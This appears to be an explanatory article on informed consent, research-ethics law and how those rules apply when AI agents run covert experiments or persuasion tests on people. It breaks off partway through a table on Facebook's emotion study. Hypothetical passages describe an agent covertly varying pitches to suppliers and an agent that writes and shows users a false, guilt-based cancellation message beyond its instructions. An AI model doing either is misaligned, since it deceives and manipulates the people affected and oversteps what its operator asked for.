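# AI agents that run experiments on people without their knowledge, and the research ethics that apply

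## Experiments on people, informed consent and the part AI can play

Someone who experiments on people deliberately treats them differently to learn what effect the treatment has. Universities and hospitals run such experiments under rules that took shape after the Second World War. Researchers must normally explain the study to the people in it and get their agreement. A review board (called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States and a research ethics committee elsewhere) must normally approve the study before it starts. Companies that run websites and apps also experiment on their users, usually without telling them.

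Some AI systems now write the messages that participants in experiments read, and others propose tests or run them. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, email or code to pursue a goal over many steps, can also try out an approach on a person simply because the reply would help with its task. The rules of research ethics were written with a human experimenter in mind, someone who could explain the study, notice distress and answer for the outcome. How well those rules fit an AI system depends partly on how much of the experiment the system does.

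### What counts as an experiment

Suppose a café owner wants to sell more pastries. She asks some customers "Anything to eat with that?", says nothing to others, and counts the pastries sold each way. This is an experiment because she deliberately treats customers differently and measures an outcome in order to learn. Asking every customer would just be a sales habit, because she would have nothing to compare it with. If a new barista kept forgetting to ask and the owner later noticed a dip in the till records, she would have learned from observation without anyone experimenting on the customers.

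The customers in her tally are unwitting subjects: people in an experiment who do not know that it is taking place.

If the owner tosses a coin to decide whether to ask each customer her question, she is running an A/B test, a live comparison that randomly gives users different versions of a product or message and measures their behaviour. *SEAByTE* (2022), which describes software for automating such tests, lists the prerequisites: an agreed metric, enough users (usually thousands), an easy way to assign them to versions, and little or no interference between users. Without the coin, the owner might ask only the customers who look hungry, and then she could not separate the effect of her question from the effect of their hunger. Random assignment balances such factors between the groups, so only the change itself or chance can explain a difference, as *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis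 of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) says of such experiments in general.

*Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes technology companies running hundreds if not thousands of tests at once, each with millions of users. Some of those users get the worse version. *SimGym* (2026), which proposes trying out shop designs on simulated shoppers first, notes that a failed design in an ordinary A/B test can spoil real customers' visits before the company detects the problem and withdraws it.

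In an adaptive experiment, the chance of being assigned each treatment changes as results come in. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) contrasts this with the classical design, where the chances stay fixed, for example at 50–50. An adaptive algorithm uses earlier participants' responses to assign more of the later participants to whichever treatment has worked best so far. It may also use each person's characteristics, so that two people who arrive at the same moment have different chances of getting a given treatment.

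Suppose 12% of customers buy a pastry when they hear the café owner's question and 8% buy one when they don't. With 1,000 customers split evenly, she can expect 60 + 40 = 100 sales. If 800 hear the question and 200 do not, she can expect 96 + 16 = 112. But the estimate for the smaller group is now less precise, so the standard error of the difference between the two rates (roughly, how far chance alone would push it) rises from about 1.9 percentage points to 2.2. The true gap of 4 points falls from 2.1 standard errors to 1.8, and researchers conventionally want about 2 before they call a result significant. *Computing the Performance of A New Adaptive Sampling Algorithm* (2023) describes this as a conflict between "learning" and "earning". The earnings go to the patients in a clinical trial, which makes a good ethical case for adapting, but to the owner in the café.

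Two further terms are defined by what the experimenter wants to find out. A persuasion trial measures how far a message or conversation changes what people believe or do. A behavioural probe is an action taken mainly to learn how a particular person will respond. The owner is probing a regular if she quotes him a higher price for his coffee just to see whether he objects. She has no comparison group and learns about only one man, so a probe can fail to qualify as an experiment. It also fits poorly with legal definitions of research as work meant to produce general knowledge, though the man may still mind being probed.

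### Where the duty to ask comes from

The modern consent rule begins with the trials of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, written as a standard for judging the doctors, has ten points, and the first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must consent without force, fraud or deceit, and must know the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods and foreseeable hazards. Later points allow the subject to end the experiment and require the scientist in charge to end it if injury, disability or death looks likely.

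Under the Nuremberg Code, every individual who "initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" has a personal duty to check the quality of consent, and that duty "may not be delegated to another with impunity". The drafters can only have been thinking of delegation to other people, but on a plain reading, a person who sets an AI system to experiment on others has still initiated the experiment and keeps the duty.

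In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of them with syphilis, to record how the disease progressed without treatment. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the researchers did not obtain informed consent, told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood", and gave them free medical exams, free meals and burial insurance in return for taking part. By 1943 penicillin had become the treatment of choice, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ended only in 1972, after an Associated Press story led to an official inquiry. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study (1932–1972)*, the exposure led to changes in federal law on human trials.

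In 1974 Congress created a national commission to identify the principles behind ethical research. The commission published its answer in 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. It names three principles and ties each to a practical requirement:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Informed consent follows from it.
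- Beneficence means doing no harm, making possible benefits as large as possible and possible harms as small as possible. It requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits. It governs the selection of subjects, and the commission's example was Tuskegee, where researchers used poor rural Black men to study a disease by no means confined to them.

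A harmless experiment on someone who doesn't know about it may satisfy the principle of beneficence but still violate the principle of respect, because nobody gave the person a choice. Much of the argument about online experiments is about how much that violation matters when the harm is small.

### What valid consent contains

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after being told what will happen and what the risks are. The Belmont Report lists three elements of consent: information, comprehension and voluntariness.

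For information, US regulations supply a checklist. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an investigator must tell each subject:

- that the study is research, what it is for, how long it will take and what will happen, including which procedures are experimental;
- the foreseeable risks and the benefits that anyone may reasonably expect;
- any alternative treatment that might suit the subject better;
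- how far the records will stay confidential, and whether others may later reuse the data;
- what compensation or medical care is available after an injury, if the risk is more than minimal;
- whom to contact with questions or after a harm;
- that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or stopping carries no penalty.

The same regulations forbid wording that makes subjects appear to give up their legal rights. A notice on the café door saying that the owner "sometimes tries things out" would meet almost none of the requirements for informed consent.

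The Belmont Report makes investigators responsible for finding out whether subjects have understood the information, and this obligation grows with the risks. A long text that people scroll past does little to meet it.

Consent is voluntary only if it is free of coercion, meaning an overt threat, and undue influence, meaning an excessive or improper reward or other overture. The commission admitted that nobody can say precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. The line is even harder to draw when the recruiter is an AI system tuned to get people to say yes, because a high rate of agreement could reflect the system's skill at persuasion more than the volunteers' wishes.

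### When deception is tolerated, and what debriefing is for

Some questions are hard to study if the subjects know too much. To deal with this, researchers may use incomplete disclosure, which leaves something out, or deception, which leads people to believe something false. Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, uses the Turing test as an example of incomplete disclosure. People who have agreed to talk to either a human or a computer need not be told in advance which one they will get. They know what kind of study they are in. It would be deception if the researcher assured them that every partner was human.

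The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure only if the research truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief participants where appropriate and share the results with them. It adds that researchers must answer direct questions about the research truthfully, and must distinguish disclosure that would ruin a study from disclosure that would merely be inconvenient. If the requirement of truthful answers were applied to a chatbot in a study, the chatbot could not deny that an experiment was going on when a participant asked.

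Psychologists have gone further and permitted deception within limits. A 1982 text of the American Psychological Association (APA), which Athabasca University's *Principle E* reproduces for students, requires the investigator to decide whether the study's value justifies the deception, to check for alternatives that avoid it, and to give participants a sufficient explanation as soon as possible. Trott describes present practice similarly and adds that boards typically allow deception only where the study carries no physical or psychological risk. The defence is that people can agree to the risks of a study even if the researcher has misled them about its purpose. The objection, which Athabasca University calls a serious ethical dilemma, is that some of them might have refused if they had known the truth. The defence also doesn't cover people who don't know they are in a study, because they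 haven't agreed to anything. The APA is now revising its ethics code; its convention session *Ethics Committee Presents* refers to a draft and to a public comment period that ended in March 2025.

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what was done to them and why. Under Athabasca University's *Principle H*, it should increase people's understanding of the experiment and remove harmful effects of the deception, and the investigator should stay open to questions. Good practice in psychology also includes letting people who were deceived withdraw their data. None of this restores the choice they had at the start. Debriefing also requires a record of who received which treatment and a way to reach them. The café owner has no such record and no way to reach the customers, who have long since left.

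### Four divisions of labour between people and AI

AI researchers have taken up these norms unevenly. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to go through papers published between 2021 and 2023 at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. Of the papers that collected original data from people, 25.8% reported independent ethics review and 17.5% reported consent. The share reporting consent was 43.8% at NeurIPS and 2.6% at AAAI. Some researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it.

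In those studies, people were still the experimenters. Once an AI system takes over part of the job, there are four possible arrangements, depending on who chose the treatment and whether a person approved the particular test before anyone was exposed to it. "Operator" here means the person or organisation that sets an AI agent its task and gives it access to the world.

| Division of labour | Who chooses the treatments | Who approves each test | Who knows beforehand |
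|---|---|---|---|
| People design and AI delivers the treatment | People | People | The researchers or company staff |
| AI designs and people launch | The AI system | People | The staff who approve the test |
| AI designs and launches within limits set by people | The AI system | Nobody, test by test | Staff know that tests will happen, but perhaps not which |
| An agent probes people in pursuit of another task | The AI agent | Nobody | Possibly no person at all |

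The people on the receiving end are missing from the last column because they may know nothing in any of the four cases.

When people design the experiment and AI delivers the treatment, it is clear who must follow the existing rules. If the café owner writes two sales pitches and has a chatbot use them in her ordering app, she knows the question, the treatments and the customers involved, and she could ask for consent or debrief people later. She may not know the exact wording, since a language model composes its replies as it goes. A review board can therefore approve the instructions but cannot read in advance what each person will be told. The model has only the information its users supply, which may be false. Trott recounts that in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, the researchers told the model in one prompt that the Reddit users had given informed consent when they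 had not.

In one arrangement, an AI system proposes treatments and a person decides which ones go live. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that generates strategies for tests of recommendation services. In an offline evaluation, its proposals scored 8.126 on average, against 6.704 for the best general-purpose language model working alone. The evaluation scored the ideas on criteria such as correctness and novelty, which did not require showing them to users. This may not be the main way companies use AI. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes early ambitions to automate the invention of hypotheses and treatments, but almost half of the requests to the system were for fetching results. When AI does supply the ideas, the person who approves them can still stop a bad one. How much that protects users depends on whether the person reads each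 proposal or approves them in batches without careful review.

If AI designs and launches tests within limits set by people, those people approve the limits rather than each test. The café owner might tell the system to raise pastry sales, never to offer a discount above 10%, and to stop any test that increases complaints. The complaint rate would then be a guardrail metric, a measure that a live test must not worsen beyond a set limit. She knows the goal and the limits, and she can look up afterwards what the system tried, but on a given morning she may not know which customers are in which test. Consent is especially difficult because the regulations require people to be told a study's purpose, procedures and duration before they take part, and she cannot describe tests that the system has yet to invent. At most she could describe the kinds of test that her limits allow. Guardrail metrics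 also catch only the harms that somebody thought to measure.

In the remaining arrangement, an agent probes people while pursuing another task, and nobody has planned an experiment. Suppose the owner asks an agent to find cheaper flour. It writes to twelve suppliers, mentions a rival's quote to some, tells others that money is tight, compares the replies and uses the more successful story from then on. The owner knows only that she asked for cheaper flour, and the suppliers believe they are dealing with an ordinary enquiry. Only the agent's logs show that it varied the message and compared the results, and perhaps nobody reads them. "Intention to learn" may be the wrong phrase for software, but the agent still gave suppliers different treatments, compared them and based its later messages on the comparison.

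An agent that sends one message to see whether a supplier will budge does not seem to be experimenting on people. Human buyers test their suppliers all the time, nobody expects them to ask for consent, and the ordinary rules against lying in business cover most of what could go wrong. But as the agent contacts more people and varies its approach more systematically, the activity comes to resemble a persuasion trial with no protocol for a board to review and no researcher who knows that anyone needs debriefing.

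## What the rules require and whom they bind

An agent that tests different messages on strangers may break several laws or none, depending on where the strangers live, who funded the work and what the operator hoped to learn. Legal texts are good evidence of what a regulator could demand of the operator, but weaker evidence of how companies behave, because a regulator may never enforce a rule. Courts also seem to have said little about several of the points below.

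An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A video-streaming company in California puts an AI agent in charge of its cancellation page and asks it to write two messages and find out which one persuades more people to stay. Over a few weeks, 10,000 users click "Cancel". Half of them, chosen at random, see "Your access ends on 31 March", and the rest see "Your family will miss the shows you watch together". The agent records who goes through with the cancellation, and none of the users knows about the test. Of these users, 6,000 live in the United States, 3,500 in the European Union and 500 in Switzerland.

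### The Common Rule

Many US federal agencies have adopted the same regulation on human-subjects research, so it is called the Common Rule. HHS's version is Title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the source of the consent checklist given earlier. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has taken steps to make the Rule apply.

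The streaming company paid for its own test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices companies' dealings with consumers, but it has not adopted the Common Rule, so its authority over the company does not bring the test under the Rule. The Rule therefore stops here, however upsetting the messages are. (Companies that test drugs or medical devices are in a different position, because the Food and Drug Administration has its own consent rules.)

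The rest of the Rule still matters, because Maryland has adopted it without the funding condition and many universities apply it to all their studies as a matter of policy. Three terms decide what it covers:

- **Research** is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can qualify. Journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security operations do not.
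- A **human subject** is a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research obtains information by intervening or interacting with that person, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. Intervening includes manipulating someone's surroundings for research purposes.
- **Investigator** has no definition. The only hint is a remark in brackets that an investigator may be a professional or a student.

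A cancellation page is part of a user's surroundings, and the agent changes it to record the user's response. The 10,000 users therefore look very much like human subjects if the test is research, so whether the rules apply depends almost entirely on whether it is.

### Research and ordinary business

The company wants to know which message works better on its own subscribers so that it can use that one. On the usual reading, this is not an attempt to produce generalizable knowledge. For the same reason, most company A/B tests fall outside the definition of research, and would even if the government funded them.

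The definition depends on what the experimenter designed the test to do, so two tests can be classified differently even if users experience them identically. If a data scientist at the company sets up the same two messages because she wants to write a paper on guilt and consumer choice, she is doing research. If she thinks of the paper only when the results come in, the test itself was not research, although her later analysis of the data may be.

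The distinction comes from medicine. The Belmont Report separates research from practice, which it defines as treatment designed solely to help the individual patient and reasonably expected to work. A doctor who tries a second drug because the first one failed is practising medicine, and her duty to the patient protects him. A message meant to keep someone paying is not designed for that person's benefit, and the company owes the person no comparable duty. An A/B test can therefore fall outside the rules for research without being subject to anything like the ethics of medical practice.

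James Grimmelmann, a law professor, gives a more realistic account of companies' motives on his blog, The Laboratorium (2015). A company may serve its users directly, by showing them the most relevant search results, or indirectly, by experimenting on them to improve later results. It may also serve itself directly, by nudging people to buy expensive items, or indirectly, by learning how to nudge them more effectively. The cancellation test falls into this last category.

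Meyer (2015) defends corporate experiments in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*. She describes an "A/B illusion", in which people object to comparing two practices even though they would have accepted either one if the company had imposed it on everyone. The company could have shown the family message to all 10,000 users without asking anybody, and then nobody would have learned whether it worked. This is a good argument against treating random assignment as wrong in itself. The argument is weaker when the company should not have sent one of the messages to anyone, which is more likely when an agent writes its own messages, because perhaps nobody has checked them.

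AI agents may also make research harder to distinguish from business. Suppose the streaming company rents its agent from a vendor, and the vendor's agents run similar tests for 300 other firms and pool what they learn. A finding such as "mentioning children reduces cancellations" would then be about more than one company's subscribers. The vendor could still say that it is trying to improve its product, not contribute to knowledge. The Rule's text does not settle whether knowledge that stays inside a company can be generalizable.

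### The exemption for benign interventions

Some research is exempt from most of the Common Rule. The exemption closest to an online test covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as having people play an online game or divide a small sum of money with someone else. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The investigator must also have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The subjects must be adults who respond in words, by entering data or on a recording.

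The researcher must also record the answers so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, unless the answers would be harmless if disclosed or a review board carries out a limited review of the privacy protections.

The cancellation test might meet all of these conditions and still not qualify, because the exemption also requires subjects to agree to the intervention beforehand. If the research deceives them about its nature or purpose, they must have agreed to take part after being told that they would be unaware of or misled about that nature or purpose. The exemption therefore can't cover an experiment that a company or an agent runs on people without their knowledge.

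### What a waiver of consent requires

Researchers who want to study unwitting subjects must instead ask a review board for a waiver of consent. The board must find that the study meets all five of these criteria:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort to be expected is no more likely or severe than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.
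- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If the study uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it with information in a form that does not identify people.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information after taking part.

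Two sentences on a cancellation page probably pose minimal risk to most people, though the family message may upset a recently bereaved user. The company could argue that it could not practicably ask users first, because those who knew about the test would behave differently. It would find it harder to explain why it needs names, since it could count cancellations without them.

The criterion on rights and welfare is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose that 70% of the users who see the plain message cancel, against 64% of those who see the family message. Among 5,000 users, that difference is 300 people. At $12 each, they pay a total of $3,600 a month for a service they had been about to leave. Some will be glad they stayed. But the test succeeds for the company exactly when people spend money they had decided not to spend, and a board would have to ask whether that is compatible with their welfare.

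The company could easily tell users afterwards, because each of them has an account, and it could offer a refund in the same email. It would have little commercial reason to do either voluntarily.

Besides deciding on a waiver, the board must find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and to the importance of the knowledge. What a company learns from testing a retention message would probably not rank high in importance. Under the regulations, however, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could consider the risks to the 5,000 people who see the family message in the test, but it should not consider the possibility that the company will later use the same technique on millions. That later use may be the greater danger if an agent is learning which kinds of pressure work.

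Only a board can grant a waiver, so a manager's decision that the test is harmless does not count as one. The Rule requires a board to have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are not, and someone with no other tie to the institution.

### Maryland's statute and Grimmelmann's argument

Maryland removed the funding condition with a law that took effect on 1 October 2002, according to the state Attorney General's office. Under the statute, reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), anyone conducting research on a human subject must follow the federal regulations. This applies to all such research, even where a federal provision limits the regulations to certain research. The statute uses the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject".

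When the bill passed, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) advised the governor that it closed a gap in federal law by covering research regardless of who funds it. He also concluded that the federal exemptions still apply. Anyone who relies on one needs a reasonable process for deciding whether a study is exempt, and he quoted a warning in federal guidance against letting investigators decide this themselves.

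In 2014 Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that the statute covered Facebook's emotion study and OkCupid's tests of false match scores. In a letter to Maryland's Attorney General, they called the companies' conduct a "blatant violation" of the law, MediaPost reported. They argued that Maryland requires consent and board review for research on people, whoever pays for it, and that the companies had done such research without either. Facebook's lawyer had repeatedly described the emotion study as research in a letter to Grimmelmann.

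Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) replied that calling something research does not bring it within the legal definition. It argued that Facebook had wanted to improve its service, and that publishing some of the results did not change that. It added that if Grimmelmann were right, a blogger whose software rotates headlines to find the most popular one would need a review board, as would a company that asks people whether they prefer Coke or Pepsi.

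The cola example is poor because the Common Rule exempts taste tests and consumer acceptance studies of safe foods, and Maryland kept the exemptions. This exemption even supports Grimmelmann's argument a little, since it would be unnecessary if consumer studies could never be research. The headline example is much better because a blogger who wants more readers for one article is not trying to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and the Maryland statute adopted that part of the federal definition unchanged.

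Grimmelmann's argument therefore seems strong for an experiment that academics helped to design and then published as a finding about human emotion, but weak for a routine product test such as the cancellation test. About 110 of that test's American users would live in Maryland if subscribers are distributed in proportion to the population, but the statute protects them only if the test is research.

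It is also unclear whether the law covers research run from another state. The legislature's note on the bill, Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Human Subject Research* (2002), describes it as protecting subjects of research "in the State". A company that runs a test from California on a user in Baltimore could argue that the research took place outside Maryland, and the user could answer that the intervention appeared on her screen at home.

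Enforcement is limited too. The Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction or other relief, but may not duplicate federal enforcement or sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted. In 2014, Attorney General Doug Gansler promised only to review the allegations, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. The dispute does not appear to have led to a court ruling on whether the statute applies to platforms.

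### Consumer protection and the DETOUR Act

The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive business practices whether or not they are research. AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, a summary of an article by Grimmelmann, reports his view that experimenting on users without informing them may itself be a deceptive practice, and sometimes an unfair one. He also argues that accepting a site's terms of service is not informed consent, because it gives users no chance to opt out of the experiments. In the cancellation test, the FTC would probably care more about the messages than about the experiment. The message "Your family will miss the shows" plays on guilt but is hard to call false.

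Four US senators proposed a more direct rule, the *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR Act). It would have applied to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period. These services could not have divided users into groups for "covered research" without each user's express consent, and agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted. Users under 17 could not have given consent at all.

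The bill would also have required the company to tell affected users about the general purpose of the research at least every 90 days, let them opt out later, and delete data collected without proper consent. If it could not delete the data, it would have had to end the research. An independent review board would have had the power to reject studies. The company would have had to register the board with the FTC and disclose its members' names, pay and conflicts of interest in the registration.

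The bill's weak point was its definition of covered research, which included only behavioural or psychological research whose interventions the experimenter had designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". If the streaming company were large enough, the family message would arguably qualify, but the plain notice about 31 March would not. An agent told only to reduce cancellations might choose emotional messages because they work, and the company could then say that nobody had designed them to change how users feel.

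The DETOUR Act binds nobody because it never became law. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced DETOUR (Deceptive Experiences to Online Users Reduction) Act (S 2708)* records that senators introduced it as S. 2708 on 27 July 2023. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, marks it as defunct in its entry *DETOUR Act* (2023).

### The EU AI Act

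European law gives more protection to the 3,500 users in the EU, although little of it treats them as subjects of an experiment. The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use one in their work. The streaming company is a deployer if it rents the agent, and both a deployer and a provider if it built the agent itself.

| Provision | Main requirement | Who must comply | Applies from |
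|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 60 and 61 | Informed consent before certain high-risk systems are tried out in the real world | Providers and prospective providers | 2 August 2026 |
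| Main duties for high-risk systems | Risk management, human oversight and record-keeping, among others | Mostly providers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The dates in the last row come from the Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties it postponed are in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 60 and 61, so those two articles appear to keep the Act's general starting date.

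Article 5 applies only if all of its conditions hold. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The family message probably does not meet the harm condition, since most people can afford another month of television and can cancel the next day.

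The ban in Article 5 covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices accept that a system may have learned manipulative techniques in training without anybody intending it to. A company therefore could not escape the ban merely by showing that its agent came up with the technique.

Article 50 requires disclosure that a system is AI, but not that an experiment is going on. If the agent chats with users about why they are leaving, they must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. If it only writes two fixed sentences for a web page, it is doubtful whether it interacts with them directly. Either way, Article 50 would give users no reason to suspect that other people are seeing a different message.

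Articles 60 and 61 come closest to the consent rules of medical research. Before the test, participants must be told its nature, aims, conditions and expected duration, and their right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. They must also be told how to ask for the system's decisions about them to be reversed or disregarded. The provider must document their consent and give them a copy. It also needs a testing plan and approval, which can be tacit, from a national authority. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length.

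These protections apply only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing people's credit, and the cancellation page is not on that list. They also cover only tests of whether the AI system works, not experiments that an agent already in use runs on people. The company would need informed consent to test an unfinished AI recruiter on real applicants, but it can test guilt-inducing messages on departing subscribers without their consent.

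### Data protection and Swiss law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies once the streaming company links a message and a cancellation to an identifiable user. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer their services to people there. The streaming company needs a legal basis for using the data, and consent is only one option. It would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against users' interests and rights. It must explain its purposes in a privacy notice, and users can object to this use of their data.

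This is real protection, but a sentence in the notice about "improving our services" falls far short of the Common Rule's checklist. The GDPR governs what happens to the data about the user much more than whether anyone should have shown her the message. If the agent kept only two running totals and no record of individuals, the GDPR would barely apply to the results, although the users' experience would be the same.

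Switzerland has a similar data-protection law and also a Human Research Act, which requires researchers to get an ethics committee's approval for research on human diseases or on the structure and function of the human body. A test of cancellation messages involves neither, so the Act does not protect the 500 Swiss users. Much research on opinions and persuasion also falls outside the Act, and the University of Zurich committee that reviewed the Reddit experiment could only give advice. The Act might well apply if the company sold an app for people giving up smoking and studied how its messages affected relapse.

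### If a university joins

Suppose a psychology professor helps design the two messages to learn how guilt affects consumers, and the US National Science Foundation, which has adopted the Common Rule, funds her work. The test is now federally supported research, so it cannot begin until the university has certified that a review board approved it. The professor also needs the users' consent or a waiver, and the criterion about their welfare becomes a practical obstacle.

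The Common Rule also covers the company, because its definition of an institution includes private entities and each institution in a joint project is responsible for safeguarding the subjects. Under federal guidance, whether an institution is "engaged" in research depends mainly on whether its people intervene with subjects or obtain identifiable data about them. Here the company does so through its agent. If the professor is based in Maryland, the state statute applies with far less doubt about the research's purpose or location, even if she has no federal money.

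The requirements change a lot if the researcher joins only after the company has run the test for its own reasons, removed the names and sent her the results. Under the HHS text, secondary research on such data can be exempt if the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and does not try to re-identify them. She can then publish the same paper without the users' consent or review by a full board.

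Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls it "IRB laundering" when a regulated institution abuses this route by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one to avoid review and consent. Laundering is hard to tell from honest reuse of data. If the professor suggested the two messages in an email before the test, she helped to design the experiment, even if someone else ran it. An agent makes such influence harder to trace. She might publish a theory of guilt that the agent later finds and applies, or she might give the company a prompt that contains her hypothesis. Publishing the theory hardly makes her an investigator, but giving the company the prompt is much like sending the email.

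In the EU, a university's involvement may weaken one protection, because the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An agent built only for the professor's study could therefore fall outside the Act, but the company's commercial agent would not qualify for the exemption.

### If the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the agent detects that the family message is working well and writes a third one by itself: "Cancel now and your children's profiles will be deleted tonight". The claim is false, and the agent shows it to 400 users before an employee notices.

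The Common Rule still does not apply to the company acting alone, because the research still has no federal funding. Consumer law becomes much more relevant, since the FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. The false message is also more likely to be prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act, although the harm may still be too small. Under the GDPR, the company remains responsible as the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A vendor that supplied the agent could also become a controller if it used the data for its own purposes.

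If the university is involved and a board has approved two messages, adding a third is a change the board never saw. The Common Rule requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting proposed changes and for ensuring that investigators follow the approved plan in the meantime. The only exception is for a change needed to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. The university would have to report any serious noncompliance to the board and to federal officials, and the board could suspend the study. A waiver granted for the original messages would not cover the 400 users.

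The reporting rules work only if the people running a study know when they have departed from the plan.

### Can an agent be an investigator?

One could try to argue that the rules bind nobody when an agent runs the whole test. Under the Common Rule, a person is a human subject only if an investigator obtains information about that person. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) reads "investigator" as any individual involved in conducting the research, and an AI agent is not an individual in the legal sense. By this argument, the test has no investigator, so the people in it are not human subjects and a board has nothing to review.

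The argument has some support in the wording, but it would also mean that a survey run by software has no investigator once the researcher goes home for the night. Survey software has sent questionnaires and collected answers for decades without anyone supposing this. The person who set up the study is conducting it through the software, even when the software makes more of the choices.

Many of the duties also fall on someone other than the investigator. The Common Rule requires institutions to promise compliance in writing, obtain approval and safeguard subjects. Maryland's ban applies to any "person", which the state's code defines to include companies. The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, and the GDPR places them on controllers. The argument therefore fails for the cancellation test. The company asked for an experiment, chose its purpose and gave the agent access to the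 users, so any duty that exists is the company's.

This reply is less satisfying for tasks that only an investigator can perform. The Common Rule requires the investigator to give people sufficient opportunity to discuss whether to take part. To claim the exemption for benign interventions, the investigator must have no reason to think that people will be offended or embarrassed. Suppose a user tells the agent that the family message reached her a week after her husband's funeral, and no employee reads the conversation. The company's logs then contain such a reason, but no one at the company knows about it. A regulator could treat the company as knowing what is in its logs. This seems the better rule, because otherwise a company could protect itself by not looking, but the text of the Common Rule does not require it.

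The reply is weakest when nobody asked for an experiment. If the company had told the agent only to "reduce cancellations", and the agent had begun to vary its messages and compare the results, the operator could still be held responsible under consumer law, data-protection law and the AI Act. But the research rules would not apply, even if the agent counted as an investigator, because neither the company nor the agent was trying to contribute to general knowledge. If a university had deployed the agent with a federal grant, the rules might apply, but they would require consent before the agent sent its first message, when no one at the university would yet know that there would be an experiment.

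## Covert field experiments by platforms and researchers before 2025

Companies and academics experimented on people without their knowledge before AI agents could do so. Facebook, OkCupid, the mental-health service Koko and two political scientists at Cornell University all ran experiments on people who had not agreed to those particular experiments, then made their findings public. Humans chose the treatments in every case, even when a language model wrote the text, so humans were responsible for any gap in consent or review.

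### Hiding emotional posts on Facebook

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether emotions spread between people without direct interaction. Laboratory studies had shown that people pick up each other's moods in person, but those studies could not separate the effect of a companion's happiness from the effect of a pleasant meeting.

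Facebook's software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. It hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID. A hidden post could reappear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed visible on the page of the friend who wrote it.

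Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removes more of the feed (4.68%) than hiding a tenth of the negative posts (2.24%). Each experimental group therefore needed its own control group. Facebook hid a matching share of posts at random from the control users so that a thinner feed could not explain the results. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted during the week.

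The outcome was the share of positive and negative words in each person's own posts. In the table, *d* is the difference between a group and its control, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary.

| Posts hidden | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
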